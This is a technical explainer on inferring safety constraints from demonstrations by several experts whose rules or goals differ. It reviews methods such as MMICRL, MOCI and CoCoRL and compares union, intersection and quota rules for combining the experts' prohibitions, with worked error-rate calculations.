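Without the walkers' names, all three explanations fit the twenty walks equally well, and no statistical method could choose between them from these data alone. With the names, the one-type explanation becomes implausible, because a walker with no preference is very unlikely to take the same route ten times in a row. That leaves different rules and different goals. The 38% is weak evidence against different goals, because it depends on how strong we assume the preferences are. If each grass or rock cell is worth 2, it rises to 95%.

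If the walkers differ only in their goals, each allows both edges and the machine has nothing to reconcile, but if their rules differ, the union rule closes every route across the grid.

The problem also arises beyond small grids. As Gaurav and colleagues note, a method that learns both rewards and constraints needs a way to choose between combinations of the two. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Jang and colleagues that explains as much of the behaviour as it can with a reward built from task features the designer picks, and treats the rest as the constraint. The result then depends on which features the designer thought relevant. For example, the method would treat Ann's behaviour around grass as a preference if the designer had included "grass" as a feature, and as a rule otherwise.

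### Evidence that separates a rule from a preference

Changing the rewards can show whether Ann is following a rule or a preference. Suppose we put a prize worth 10 on the bottom row. If Ann merely likes grass, the bottom route is now worth 6 to her and the top route still −1, so she takes the bottom route 99.9% of the time. If she has a rule against the bottom row, she stays on top. A single walk along the bottom would disprove the hard rule. Staying on top is weaker evidence for the rule, because she might value grass more than the prize, but that becomes less likely as the prize grows.

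More walks on the unchanged grid would not help. For reward learning, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that a reward learned there may fail elsewhere. The remedy is to choose environments that leave different ambiguities. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists earlier studies that narrowed down the reward this way, and others that used demonstrations from several experts. These results apply only partly to rules because they concern a reward without hidden prohibitions. But by the same reasoning, an expert's choice helps distinguish a rule from a preference when the two would lead to different choices.

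If many people with different aims avoid the same thing, that is another clue that they are following a rule. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) propose that ordinary people treat norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, and desires as particular to each person. If drivers bound for ten different destinations all avoid the same lane, a common rule explains this more simply than ten similar tastes. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) builds artificial agents on a similar assumption and finds that it greatly simplifies learning, because each agent can infer the rules without working out what every other agent believes about them. When experts conflict, though, we don't know whether they share rules.

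People also reveal rules by enforcing them. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans to judge short stories. In one, a diner named Bailey leaves a tray on the table of a restaurant that has a tray return station, and another diner, Casey, may ask Bailey to take it back. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. A story about littering produced the same pattern. This is psychology rather than constraint inference, but it suggests recording objections as well as paths and doses. If a senior nurse stops a colleague from giving dose 5, that is evidence of a rule, but it would not appear in a record of doses given.

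Few datasets include varied stakes or corrections. The two methods below therefore settle the question by assumption.

### Different rules and a common goal

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of trucks and cars, which need to keep different distances from the vehicle ahead. A dataset of vehicle trajectories may label the type of vehicle coarsely, wrongly or not at all. The paper's method, MMICRL, assumes the reward is known and the same for all types, and the designer sets the number of types beforehand. The method then repeats four steps.

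1. **Density estimation.** For each type, the program keeps a policy and generates trajectories from it. It trains a neural network on these trajectories to estimate how often that type would be in each situation and take each action there.
2. **Assignment.** The program scores every expert trajectory under each type's density and assigns the whole trajectory to the type with the highest score.
3. **Constraint inference.** The program applies Anwar and colleagues' neural-network method to each type separately, using only the expert trajectories assigned to that type.
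4. **Policy learning.** Each type's policy learns to earn the common reward within the type's current prohibitions. It also earns a bonus for behaving in ways that distinguish its type from the others.

Earlier methods for sorting demonstrations judged single steps. Qiao and colleagues judge whole trajectories, because different experts act alike much of the time. If all types are equally common, the probability that trajectory $\tau$ belongs to type $z$ is

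$$p(z\mid\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')}$$

where $p(s,a\mid z)$ is the estimated density of situation $s$ and action $a$ for type $z$. Suppose there are two types and each step of a trajectory is 1.2 times as likely under type 1 as under type 2. One step gives type 1 a probability of only 55%. Ten such steps give 86%, and fifty give 99.99%. The formula multiplies the steps as if they were independent pieces of evidence, which consecutive moments of a drive are not, so the final figure is too confident. Even so, the whole trajectory is a much better guide than any one step.

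Multiplying across more steps doesn't help if the steps don't distinguish the experts. Drs B and C give the same range of doses to patients without an arrhythmia. If they also use those doses equally often, a batch of records from only such patients could have come from either doctor.

For the bonus in the fourth step, Qiao and colleagues first derived the logarithm of $p(z\mid\tau)$, but early in training the densities are poor and this term can outweigh the reward. They replaced it with a comparison between types. For each type, the program picks the steps most typical of it and least typical of the others. The policy then earns more for resembling its own type's steps than for resembling the other types'.

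#### Tests on grids, robots and a motorway

Qiao and colleagues first ran tests on four seven-by-seven grids. Three of the grids had two types of expert, and the fourth had three types. Two methods that infer a single rule recovered only one type's constraint in each grid. A method that sorted the demonstrations by individual steps often produced policies that never reached the goal. MMICRL separated the types, and its routes closely resembled the experts'.

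The next experiments used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task had one type of robot that moved forwards and another that moved backwards, with forbidden zones on opposite sides. The experts never broke their own type's constraint. The table gives, for each type, the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policies broke that type's constraint.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
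|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, from a simple classifier | 100% / 67% | 33% / 67% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One rule, from Anwar and colleagues' method | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Sorting by individual steps | 25% / 93% | 34% / 37% | 73% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| MMICRL with the original bonus | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 34% | 52% / 50% |
| MMICRL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

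The single-rule methods did badly because no single rule fits two types of robot with opposite constraints. In Half-Cheetah, they broke the constraints in 50% to 100% of runs, while MMICRL never did. But MMICRL failed in 55% of runs for one type of Swimmer and in at least a quarter of runs for both types of Walker, which would be unacceptable for a safety rule. This may be partly because the boundary is only 0.1 units from the origin in Walker and 0.01 in Swimmer, compared with 3 in Half-Cheetah and Ant, so a slight drift is enough to break the rule.

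It is hard to tell from such results which step failed. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) criticize methods that sort demonstrations and learn rewards in one loop, because an error in either task can spread to the other. The same criticism applies to a loop that learns prohibitions. The robots are also about as easy to sort as two types can be, because their directions are opposite, while two careful doctors would differ far less.

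A preliminary test on German motorway data came closer to that situation. One type of car kept at least 20 metres from other vehicles and the other kept at least 40. Any car that obeys the 40-metre rule also obeys the 20-metre rule, so the rules differ only in strictness. Across four traffic scenes, the policy for the first type always stayed above 20 metres, and the policy for the second mostly stayed above 40. Qiao and colleagues call the result promising and plan to reduce the violations.

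Another experiment tested whether MMICRL recovers from sorting errors. In the first round of training, random wrong labels replaced the program's own assignments for 20% of the expert trajectories. The final violation rates and rewards changed little, because every later round sorts the demonstrations again. This suggests that MMICRL can recover from a poor start, but it is weaker evidence that the method can overcome a bias that persists from round to round, for example if the density network always classifies cautious car drivers as truck drivers.

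### Common rules and different goals

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the opposite assumption. All experts obey the same hard prohibitions $C$, but each belongs to one of $K$ types with its own preferences. A list of weights $w_k$ describes what type $k$ gains or loses from each feature of the environment, such as grass or rock. Since the types are unknown, the probability of a trajectory is an average over them:

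$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$$

This is Scobee and Sastry's likelihood with two additions. $R_k(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory according to type $k$'s weights, and $\pi_k$ is the share of trajectories that type $k$ produces.

We can't maximize this directly, because the best weights depend on which trajectories belong to which type, and the best sorting depends on the weights. MOCI uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between sorting the trajectories and updating the weights. It begins with random weights, equal shares and no prohibitions.

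In the expectation step, MOCI holds the weights and prohibitions fixed and calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each type. With the preferences in the example above, a walk along the top row counts 95% towards the grass-lover and 5% towards the rock-lover, whereas MMICRL would assign it entirely to one of them.

In the maximization step, MOCI holds those probabilities fixed and updates everything else. It sets each type's share to the type's average probability over all trajectories. It then adjusts the type's weights until the features the type is expected to collect match those in its trajectories, with each trajectory counting in proportion to its probability. Finally, MOCI adds prohibitions one at a time until the improvement becomes too small, as Scobee and Sastry did. It chooses from the cells that no expert visited and measures improvement by the likelihood of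 the whole dataset.

Any cell that at least one expert entered is therefore safe from prohibition, which builds the intersection rule into the method without naming it.

Expectation-maximization may settle on a poor sorting, depending on its random start. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, address this for methods that learn only rewards. They first cluster the demonstrations by their features and start from those clusters. They prove that this starting point is near-optimal if the types of behaviour are sufficiently distinct.

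#### The threshold and the unvisited cells

Shah and colleagues say that choosing the stopping threshold is arguably the most critical step. They measure the improvement from adding a prohibition as the average gain in log-likelihood per trajectory. A new prohibition must make a typical demonstration about 5% more likely to meet a threshold of 0.05, and more than seven times as likely to meet a threshold of 2.

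They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2 on a five-by-five grid, and 2 gave the fewest false prohibitions. A high threshold will always do well by that measure, since a method that forbids nothing makes no false prohibitions. On the nine cells, with Ann's and Ben's preferences already learned, forbidding the centre raises the probability of each recorded walk from 23% to 50%, a gain of 0.76 in log-likelihood. The method would find this prohibition with a threshold of 0.05 but miss it with a threshold of 2.

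With few demonstrations, MOCI has the same problem that Scobee and Sastry met with a single expert. In a six-by-six grid where water was the real hazard, MOCI correctly forbade the water cells after ten walks by a grass-lover and ten by a rock-lover. It also forbade several harmless cells, including one near the top right that neither walker had any reason to enter. False prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations, but slightly more common when the grid grew from 25 cells to 100 and the number of demonstrations stayed at 20. Accounting for the experts' different preferences therefore doesn't remove the need for demonstrations that cover enough of the grid.

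#### How much the sorting contributes

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's constraint error, the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints, was 0.027. The error was 0.25 for a method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If a method marks each of the 25 cells as either forbidden or allowed, each wrong cell adds 0.04 to the error, so 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell on average and 0.25 to about six.

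Neither competing method learns preferences, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sorting. Shah and colleagues isolated it in a separate test, using a mix of demonstrations generated by two preference types. They ran MOCI on the same demonstrations with the number of types set to one and to two, and repeated this with 50 random sets of demonstrations.

| Average over 50 sets | One type | Two types |
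|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred prohibitions that are real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real prohibitions found | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| F1, which combines the two shares | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |

With one type, the error is already as low as the headline figure. Adding a second type improves F1 by 0.016, while F1 varies between the sets with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16. It also improves the log-likelihood by 0.033 per trajectory, which Shah and colleagues report as statistically significant but which is less than the 0.05 they required before adding a single prohibition. Most of MOCI's advantage over the older methods therefore cannot come from separating the types. It more likely comes from learning a reward from the demonstrations, whereas the older methods rely on one supplied in advance.

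The second type adds so little partly because MOCI considers prohibiting only the cells that no expert visited, and that set is the same however we sort the experts. Sorting changes only how surprising it is that they all avoided a cell. It would matter more if the shared hazard lay where one type strongly wanted to go but the average expert did not, because under a single blended preference we would expect experts to avoid that area even without a prohibition.

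MMICRL and MOCI err in opposite directions on data that break their assumptions. If Ann and Ben differ only in taste, MMICRL can still sort the walks correctly, but it cannot represent tastes, so it would explain Ann's route by a false prohibition on the bottom row. If Ann does have a rule against the bottom row, and it guards against a danger that Ben has overlooked, MOCI misses the prohibition because Ben walked there. Where a missed danger does much more harm than a needless detour, it is safer to start by assuming that the rules differ and to drop a rule only when there is evidence that it was a preference.

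### Choosing the number of types

Both methods need the number of types in advance, which Shah and colleagues list among MOCI's limitations. A method given too few types has to merge experts who differ, and one given too many splits experts who agree.

Merging is dangerous when the rules differ. In a small test of MMICRL with three real types and only two allowed, one type's constraint came out wrong, repeated attempts did not correct it, and the learned policies broke the constraints 33% of the time. With two real types and three allowed, there were no violations. However, evidence from reward learning suggests that allowing too many types can make the sorting worse. Mone and colleagues tested an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL, on simulated robots with a known number of behaviours, scoring its sorting from 0 (no relation to the true groups) to 1 (a perfect match). On a hopping robot with three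 behaviours, it scored 1.00 when set to find three, 0.58 when set to find six and 0.42 when set to find twelve.

Splitting the demonstrations also leaves less evidence for each prohibition. Suppose again that dose 5 is best for one arrhythmia patient in ten, and that a doctor with no rule against it treats twenty arrhythmia patients. There is a 12% chance that dose 5 never appears in the records. If a program wrongly splits the records into two types with ten patients each, there is a 58% chance that at least one half lacks dose 5 and so seems to come from a doctor who forbids it.

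A common way to choose the number of types is to fit the model with one type, then two, then three, and compare the results on demonstrations that the model has not seen. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit but penalises every added parameter; lower scores are better. The two methods can give different answers. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how people play an economic game about contributing to a common pot, chose two intentions. The second intention brought the largest gain in fit to unseen data, 0.66, against 0.31 for the third and 0.19 for the fourth. But BIC, on its usual reading, favoured a single intention, because it rose by 75 with the second intention and by more with each one after that.

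Other methods infer the number of types from the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes through the trajectories repeatedly, assigning each one to an existing type or a new one. Before fit is taken into account, the chance of joining a type is proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, and the chance of starting a new type is proportional to a constant. If the constant is 1 and the program has already sorted twenty other trajectories, the chance of a new type is 1 in 21. A trajectory therefore starts a new type only if it fits the existing ones badly. The designer still picks the constant, which influences the number of types. Shah and colleagues suggest a related approach for MOCI. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) warns that full Bayesian versions may require too much computation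 to be practical, even for moderately sized problems.

Mone and colleagues avoid much of this work by sorting the trajectories before learning a reward for each group. They train a neural network to place similar trajectories close together, link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. On a simulated arm that reached for its targets in six designed ways, the program found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent up or down, a difference nobody had planned.

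The twelve groups reflected real differences in style of movement, but a safety rule or a goal of touching a target would rarely depend on which way an elbow bends. Sorting by behaviour alone doesn't show whether two groups differ in their rules, their goals or just their habits. It makes sense here to infer each group's prohibitions, merge the groups whose prohibitions agree, and check the merged rule on held-out demonstrations. An extra group is worth keeping if it changes what the machine may do.

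### When we know who made each demonstration

Qiao and colleagues say the major challenge in learning from a mixture of demonstrations is that the demonstrators' identities are missing. Hospital records, unlike traffic films, often name the person who made the decision. When they do, the designer can infer one rule per expert, as in the three doctors' example, and compare the rules directly.

Knowing which expert produced each trajectory also makes any further sorting more reliable. A program can add up the evidence from all of an expert's trajectories and assign the expert to a type, instead of assigning each trajectory separately. Ten trajectories that each favour type 1 only slightly can together be enough to assign the expert to that type, just as ten steps were enough within one trajectory. The program can then pool evidence from experts of the same type, which helps with those who have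 few records.

Assigning all of an expert's demonstrations to one type assumes that the expert sticks to one rule and one goal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* cites evidence that people and animals switch between distinct strategies when making decisions. A doctor might aim for quick relief at the start of a treatment and few side effects later. Assigning all of that doctor's records, or even one whole course of treatment, to a single type would mix the two aims. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Daehyung Park and colleagues that cuts trajectories into segments and infers a separate goal and constraint for each segment.

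Even when we know which expert gave each demonstration, we may not know what each expert wanted. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to guarantee safety without knowing this, provided that the demonstrations are already grouped by policy and all the experts obey the same limits. Suppose the limits apply to average totals per trip. One driver averages 2 seconds of close following and 6 of hard braking, and another averages 6 and 2. Both drivers obey the limits, whatever they are. A machine that copies each driver on half of its trips averages 4 seconds of each behavior, so it obeys them too. Any other mixture of safe policies also obeys them.

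They also proved that no behaviour outside these mixtures can be guaranteed safe, because for any such behaviour there are some goals and limits under which every expert acted optimally and the behaviour is unsafe. Without some assumption about goals, we also cannot show that anything an expert avoided is forbidden, since, as Shah and colleagues note, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Liu and colleagues object that a machine limited to mixtures of what it has seen may do very poorly on a new task. The safety guarantee for mixtures also fails if the experts' limits differ. On the nine cells, the machine would be allowed to alternate between the top and bottom rows, and if Ann's rule against the bottom row is real, it would break that rule every other time.

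We therefore can't tell from names alone whether Dr A, who never goes above dose 6, has a rule against 7 and 8 or just worries more than Dr B about side effects. The three doctors' prohibitions were inferred by assuming that they weigh relief and side effects alike. If Dr A gives side effects more weight, Dr A may judge 6 best for a patient to whom Dr B would give 7, even without a rule against 7. To test this, we can give Dr A a written case of a patient with severe symptoms who gets too little relief from dose 6 and has had no side effects. If Dr A prescribes 7, the supposed rule against it was a preference. If Dr A still refuses and says that 7 is unsafe, we have good reason to treat the prohibition as real.

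## Combining the prohibitions by union, intersection or vote

Suppose Dr A refuses to prescribe dose 7 in the written case and calls it unsafe, while Drs B and C keep prescribing it. The doctors then really follow different rules, but a machine that advises on all their patients needs a single rule. The simplest way to get one is to count how many experts forbid an action, regardless of who they are.

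### Prohibitions, permissions and quotas

Let $n$ be the number of experts and $F_i$ the set of prohibitions inferred from expert $i$. Each element $x$ pairs a situation with an action, such as "arrhythmia, dose 5". A quota rule forbids whatever at least $q$ experts forbid. In set notation, the union, intersection and quota rules are:

$$F_\cup=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}F_i,\qquad F_\cap=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}F_i,\qquad F_q=\{x : x\in F_i \text{ for at least } q \text{ experts}\}$$

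A quota of 1 gives the union rule and a quota of $n$ gives the intersection rule. For an odd number of experts, majority vote is a quota of $(n+1)/2$. Raising the quota never adds a prohibition and usually removes some.

We can describe the same rules by what they allow, but then the names swap. If $A_i$ is everything expert $i$ allows, an action escapes the union rule only when all the experts allow it. A union of prohibitions is therefore an intersection of permissions, and the reverse:

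$$\Big(\bigcup_i F_i\Big)^{c}=\bigcap_i A_i,\qquad \Big(\bigcap_i F_i\Big)^{c}=\bigcup_i A_i$$

where the raised $c$ means "everything outside the set".

Papers differ on whether a constraint set contains the forbidden points or the permitted ones, so a union of constraint sets can give either the strict rule or the lenient one. Shah and colleagues' constraint set $C$ contains the forbidden cells, so a union gives the strict rule. In *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a constraint set contains the points that satisfy the constraint, so a union gives the lenient rule. Taking the maximum can also give either rule. Kim and colleagues' constraint is a cost, so taking the highest value in each cell gives the strict rule. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) describe each safe region by a function that is zero or more inside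 it, so taking the highest value gives the lenient rule. A programmer who borrows a formula for the strict rule can check it by confirming that it forbids an action that only one expert forbids.

### The three doctors' rules combined

The table shows the doses each rule allows in the invented drug example, with majority meaning two doctors out of three.

| | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
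| No arrhythmia | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Arrhythmia | none | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |

For patients without an arrhythmia, the only dispute is over doses 7 and 8, which Dr A alone forbids. The union rule forbids both doses, while the intersection and vote rules allow them.

For patients with an arrhythmia, Dr B forbids doses 1 to 3 and Dr C forbids doses 4 and up, so the union rule forbids all ten doses. Only one doctor objects to each dose from 1 to 6, but Drs A and C both forbid 7 and 8, so a majority vote allows doses only up to 6. The intersection rule allows dose 8 based on Dr B's practice alone, which is the worst mistake in the table if Dr C is right about the danger.

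### When nothing is left to allow

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) notes that an empty safe set trivially meets any safety guarantee, so the hard part is keeping the set large enough to use. A rule that forbids everything has the same problem. In the drug example, it would leave the patient untreated, which may be more dangerous than any of the disputed doses.

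When the combined rules leave no other acceptable action, the system can fall back on a default that everyone accepts as safe. When Lindner and colleagues' program could not find an acceptable way through a simulated road junction, the car stopped in front of it and earned no reward. Stopping works at a junction but not in the fast lane of a motorway. In the drug example, the nearest equivalent is to hand the patient over to a human doctor.

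Another option is to give up some of the constraints. Ong and colleagues note that control engineers often do this with slack variables, which let a controller break a constraint in exchange for a penalty. The sizes of the penalties determine which expert's prohibition is broken, so a designer who leaves them at their default values has chosen between the experts without noticing.

The designer can also raise the quota only where the union rule allows nothing, and there allow the actions with the fewest objections. Here that gives doses 1 to 6 again. But this treats Dr B's objection to low doses and Dr C's objection to high doses as equal, although they probably guard against different harms.

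Where possible, it is better to examine the reasons for the prohibitions. If Dr C objects to doses above 3 only when nobody is watching the heart rhythm, the machine can require monitoring. All three doctors then accept doses 4 to 6, so the union of their prohibitions no longer rules out every dose.

In tasks with many steps, the set of permitted actions can become empty partway through. Suppose a lorry is often parked in the middle of a wide road, and one driver always passes it on the left while another always passes it on the right. Both approach at full speed, so the union rule allows the approach but forbids both ways past. A car that follows the rule one step at a time arrives at speed with no permitted move. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes a similar problem with three moving vehicles. Any two were far enough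 apart to avoid each other, but all three came too close despite trying to keep clear.

To prevent this, the designer can remove every situation from which no permitted action leads to another permitted situation, and repeat until none remain. The car would then have to slow down early enough to stop behind the lorry.

The lenient rule, which permits whatever any expert permits, does not have this problem if the machine can stay in each expert's permitted region forever. Ong and colleagues join several small safe regions for a spacecraft into a larger one this way. Wherever the craft is in the joint region, it is inside one of the original regions and can follow the controller that keeps it there. But they had a mathematical certificate for each region. A region inferred from an expert's records has no certificate, and the lenient rule permits every unsafe state that any region wrongly includes.

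### How often each rule errs

In this example, the rules inferred from five experts each miss 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly forbid 10% of safe ones. We assume for now that the rules' errors are independent, so if one rule is wrong about an action, the others are no more or less likely to be wrong about it.

The union rule misses a danger only if all five experts miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. It allows a safe action only if all five allow it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it wrongly forbids 41% of safe actions. The intersection rule catches a danger only if all five catch it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it misses 67% of dangers. It wrongly forbids a safe action only if all five wrongly forbid it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

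For any other quota, we add up the probabilities of the possible vote counts. If each expert misses a danger with probability $m$ and wrongly forbids a safe action with probability $f$, then

$$P(\text{missed})=\sum_{k=0}^{q-1}\binom{n}{k}(1-m)^{k}m^{\,n-k},\qquad P(\text{false})=\sum_{k=q}^{n}\binom{n}{k}f^{k}(1-f)^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of experts who forbid the action and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose them.

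| Experts needed to forbid | Dangers missed | Safe actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0.03% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 5 (intersection) | 67% | 0.001% |

Majority vote misses fewer dangers and forbids fewer safe actions than a single expert does. The union and intersection rules each nearly eliminate one of these errors but make the other much more common, and both effects grow as experts are added. With eleven such experts, the union rule would forbid 69% of safe actions, while majority vote would miss 1.2% of dangers and forbid 0.03% of safe actions.

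A quota of 2 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it misses about a ninth as many dangers as majority vote and still allows more than 90% of safe actions.

### What shared errors change

Experts who trained at the same school may have the same blind spots, so it is optimistic to assume their errors are independent. Suppose all five experts miss the same 10% of dangers and, out of a common habit, wrongly avoid the same 5% of safe actions. Each expert still misses 20% of dangers and wrongly avoids 10% of safe actions overall, so half of each expert's errors are shared, and the rest remain independent.

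| Rule | Dangers missed, independent errors | Dangers missed, half shared | Safe actions forbidden, independent errors | Safe actions forbidden, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.03% | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| Majority | 5.8% | 11% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Intersection | 67% | 50% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The union rule worsens the most because it depends on at least one expert noticing each danger. Now there are dangers that no expert notices, so it misses about 300 times as many dangers as before. It is hardly better than majority vote at catching dangers, yet it still forbids more than five times as many safe actions. If the experts shared all their errors, the three rules would give identical results, no better than those from a single expert.

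The inference method can also create shared errors. If the program assumes the wrong goal for every expert, it will misinterpret all their demonstrations in the same way. Gaps in coverage also cause shared errors. If no expert has a reason to enter a harmless cell, every inferred rule may forbid it, and then even the intersection rule keeps the false prohibition.

### Which error costs more

The choice of quota depends on how bad each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything we know, including the experts' rules. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of allowing a dangerous action and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of forbidding a safe one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and forbidding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Forbidding is cheaper when

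$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false prohibition.

To connect this threshold with a quota, we need the probability that an action is dangerous given the number of experts who forbid it. Suppose one action in ten is dangerous, so the odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and suppose the five experts' errors are independent. An expert forbids a dangerous action with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1, so each prohibition multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and each permission multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

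| Experts who forbid the action | Probability that it is dangerous | Forbid it if a missed danger costs at least this many times a false prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 17,000 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 460 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 13 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

If a missed danger is 5 times as bad as a false prohibition, majority vote is the best choice. If it is 100 times as bad, the quota should be 2, and the union rule is best only at about 460 times or more. The intersection rule makes sense only if a false prohibition is more than 100 times as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to imagine for a safety rule.

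These figures depend heavily on the experts' errors being independent. With the half-shared errors above, an action that no expert forbids has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, about 250 times the figure in the table. A unanimous prohibition is correct only 53% of the time, because the five experts may agree only out of a shared habit. The designer therefore needs to estimate how much the experts' errors overlap before relying on a vote count. These calculations also assume that the experts are equally reliable, which they rarely are.

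Mistakes can also be more harmful for some actions than for others, and the quota should then differ between them. Suppose an overdose of the drug can kill, while a dose that is too low only delays relief. The designer could rule out a dose as too high if one doctor objects, but rule it out as too low only if two do. For patients with an arrhythmia, Dr C's objection would then rule out doses of 4 and above, but Dr B's objection to doses 1 to 3 would not rule them out because no second doctor shares it. Doses 1 to 3 would remain permitted, whereas the union rule left no permitted dose.

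### Quotas built into learning algorithms

Many algorithms combine experts' rules without an explicit quota. Peng and Billard's *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) treats all the demonstrated data as allowed, so if we pool several experts' records, its method amounts to the intersection rule, as MOCI does.

Methods that learn from comparisons involve a different, implicit choice about how to combine people's judgments. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study a crowd of users who say which of two trajectories they prefer. This is preference learning rather than constraint inference, but the problem of combining people's judgments is similar. They assume that each user's reward has a personal part and a shared part, and that the shared part subtracts a large penalty $K$ for anything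 unsafe. They prove that if $K$ is large enough, every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a single reward learned from unlimited data on the whole crowd also gives any safe trajectory a higher score than any unsafe one. For trajectories of ten steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, $K$ must exceed 20.

In this model, a prohibition that only some users hold belongs to the personal part, where it has no such protection. Lin and Brown also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks every trajectory exactly as that group does. In a simulated running task, the majority of users, who wanted to stand still, supplied ten times as much data as the minority, who wanted to run. The learned reward still ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it overrated what the majority liked. Pooling data this way in effect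 gives a vote to each record rather than each expert, so a cautious expert with few records could lose to a careless one with many.

Their remedy is to learn a separate skill from each kind of user and let a higher-level policy choose among the skills to earn the most reward on a new task. This protects everyone as long as the users agree on what is unsafe. If they disagree, the policy can use the skill of whichever user allows the highest-reward action, so the result resembles the intersection rule.

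### CoCoRL and the unsafe demonstrator

Lindner and colleagues turned their result about mixtures of safe policies into an algorithm, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It has the clearest guarantee of any of these algorithms, which makes it easiest to see what the guarantee depends on. CoCoRL describes each policy $\pi$ by its average totals per trip, $f(\pi)$, such as seconds of hard braking, with later seconds counting slightly less. The experts share unknown limits on weighted sums of these totals, each of the form $\phi\cdot f(\pi)\le\xi$.

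CoCoRL allows any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals:

$$S=\Big\{\pi : f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

If we plot each of the $k$ demonstrators as a point, $S$ is their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around them. The proof that everything inside is safe takes one line:

$$\phi\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(\phi\cdot f(\pi_i)\big)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi=\xi$$

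The inequality holds for any $\phi$ and $\xi$. The program turns each flat side of the hull into a constraint, and a standard algorithm then searches for the policy that does best on the new task while staying inside the hull.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with limits on how often the machine could enter certain cells. Its policies were consistently safe, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the highest a safe policy could earn. The methods that tried to express the limits as penalties in a reward all failed to learn safe policies, including one that inferred a reward from each demonstration and averaged them. CoCoRL also stayed safe in the driving simulator, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. All the demonstrators in these tests were safe and shared the same limits, so the tests do not cover conflicting experts.

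One unsafe demonstrator breaks the guarantee. Suppose the true limit is that close following and hard braking together may not exceed 10 seconds per trip on average. Of the two drivers in the earlier example, one averages 2 seconds of close following and 6 of hard braking, and the other averages 6 and 2, so each totals 8 seconds. A third driver averages 10 and 6, for a total of 16. The hull now includes the third driver, so a machine can stay inside it and still break the limit by copying that driver on more than a quarter of its trips.

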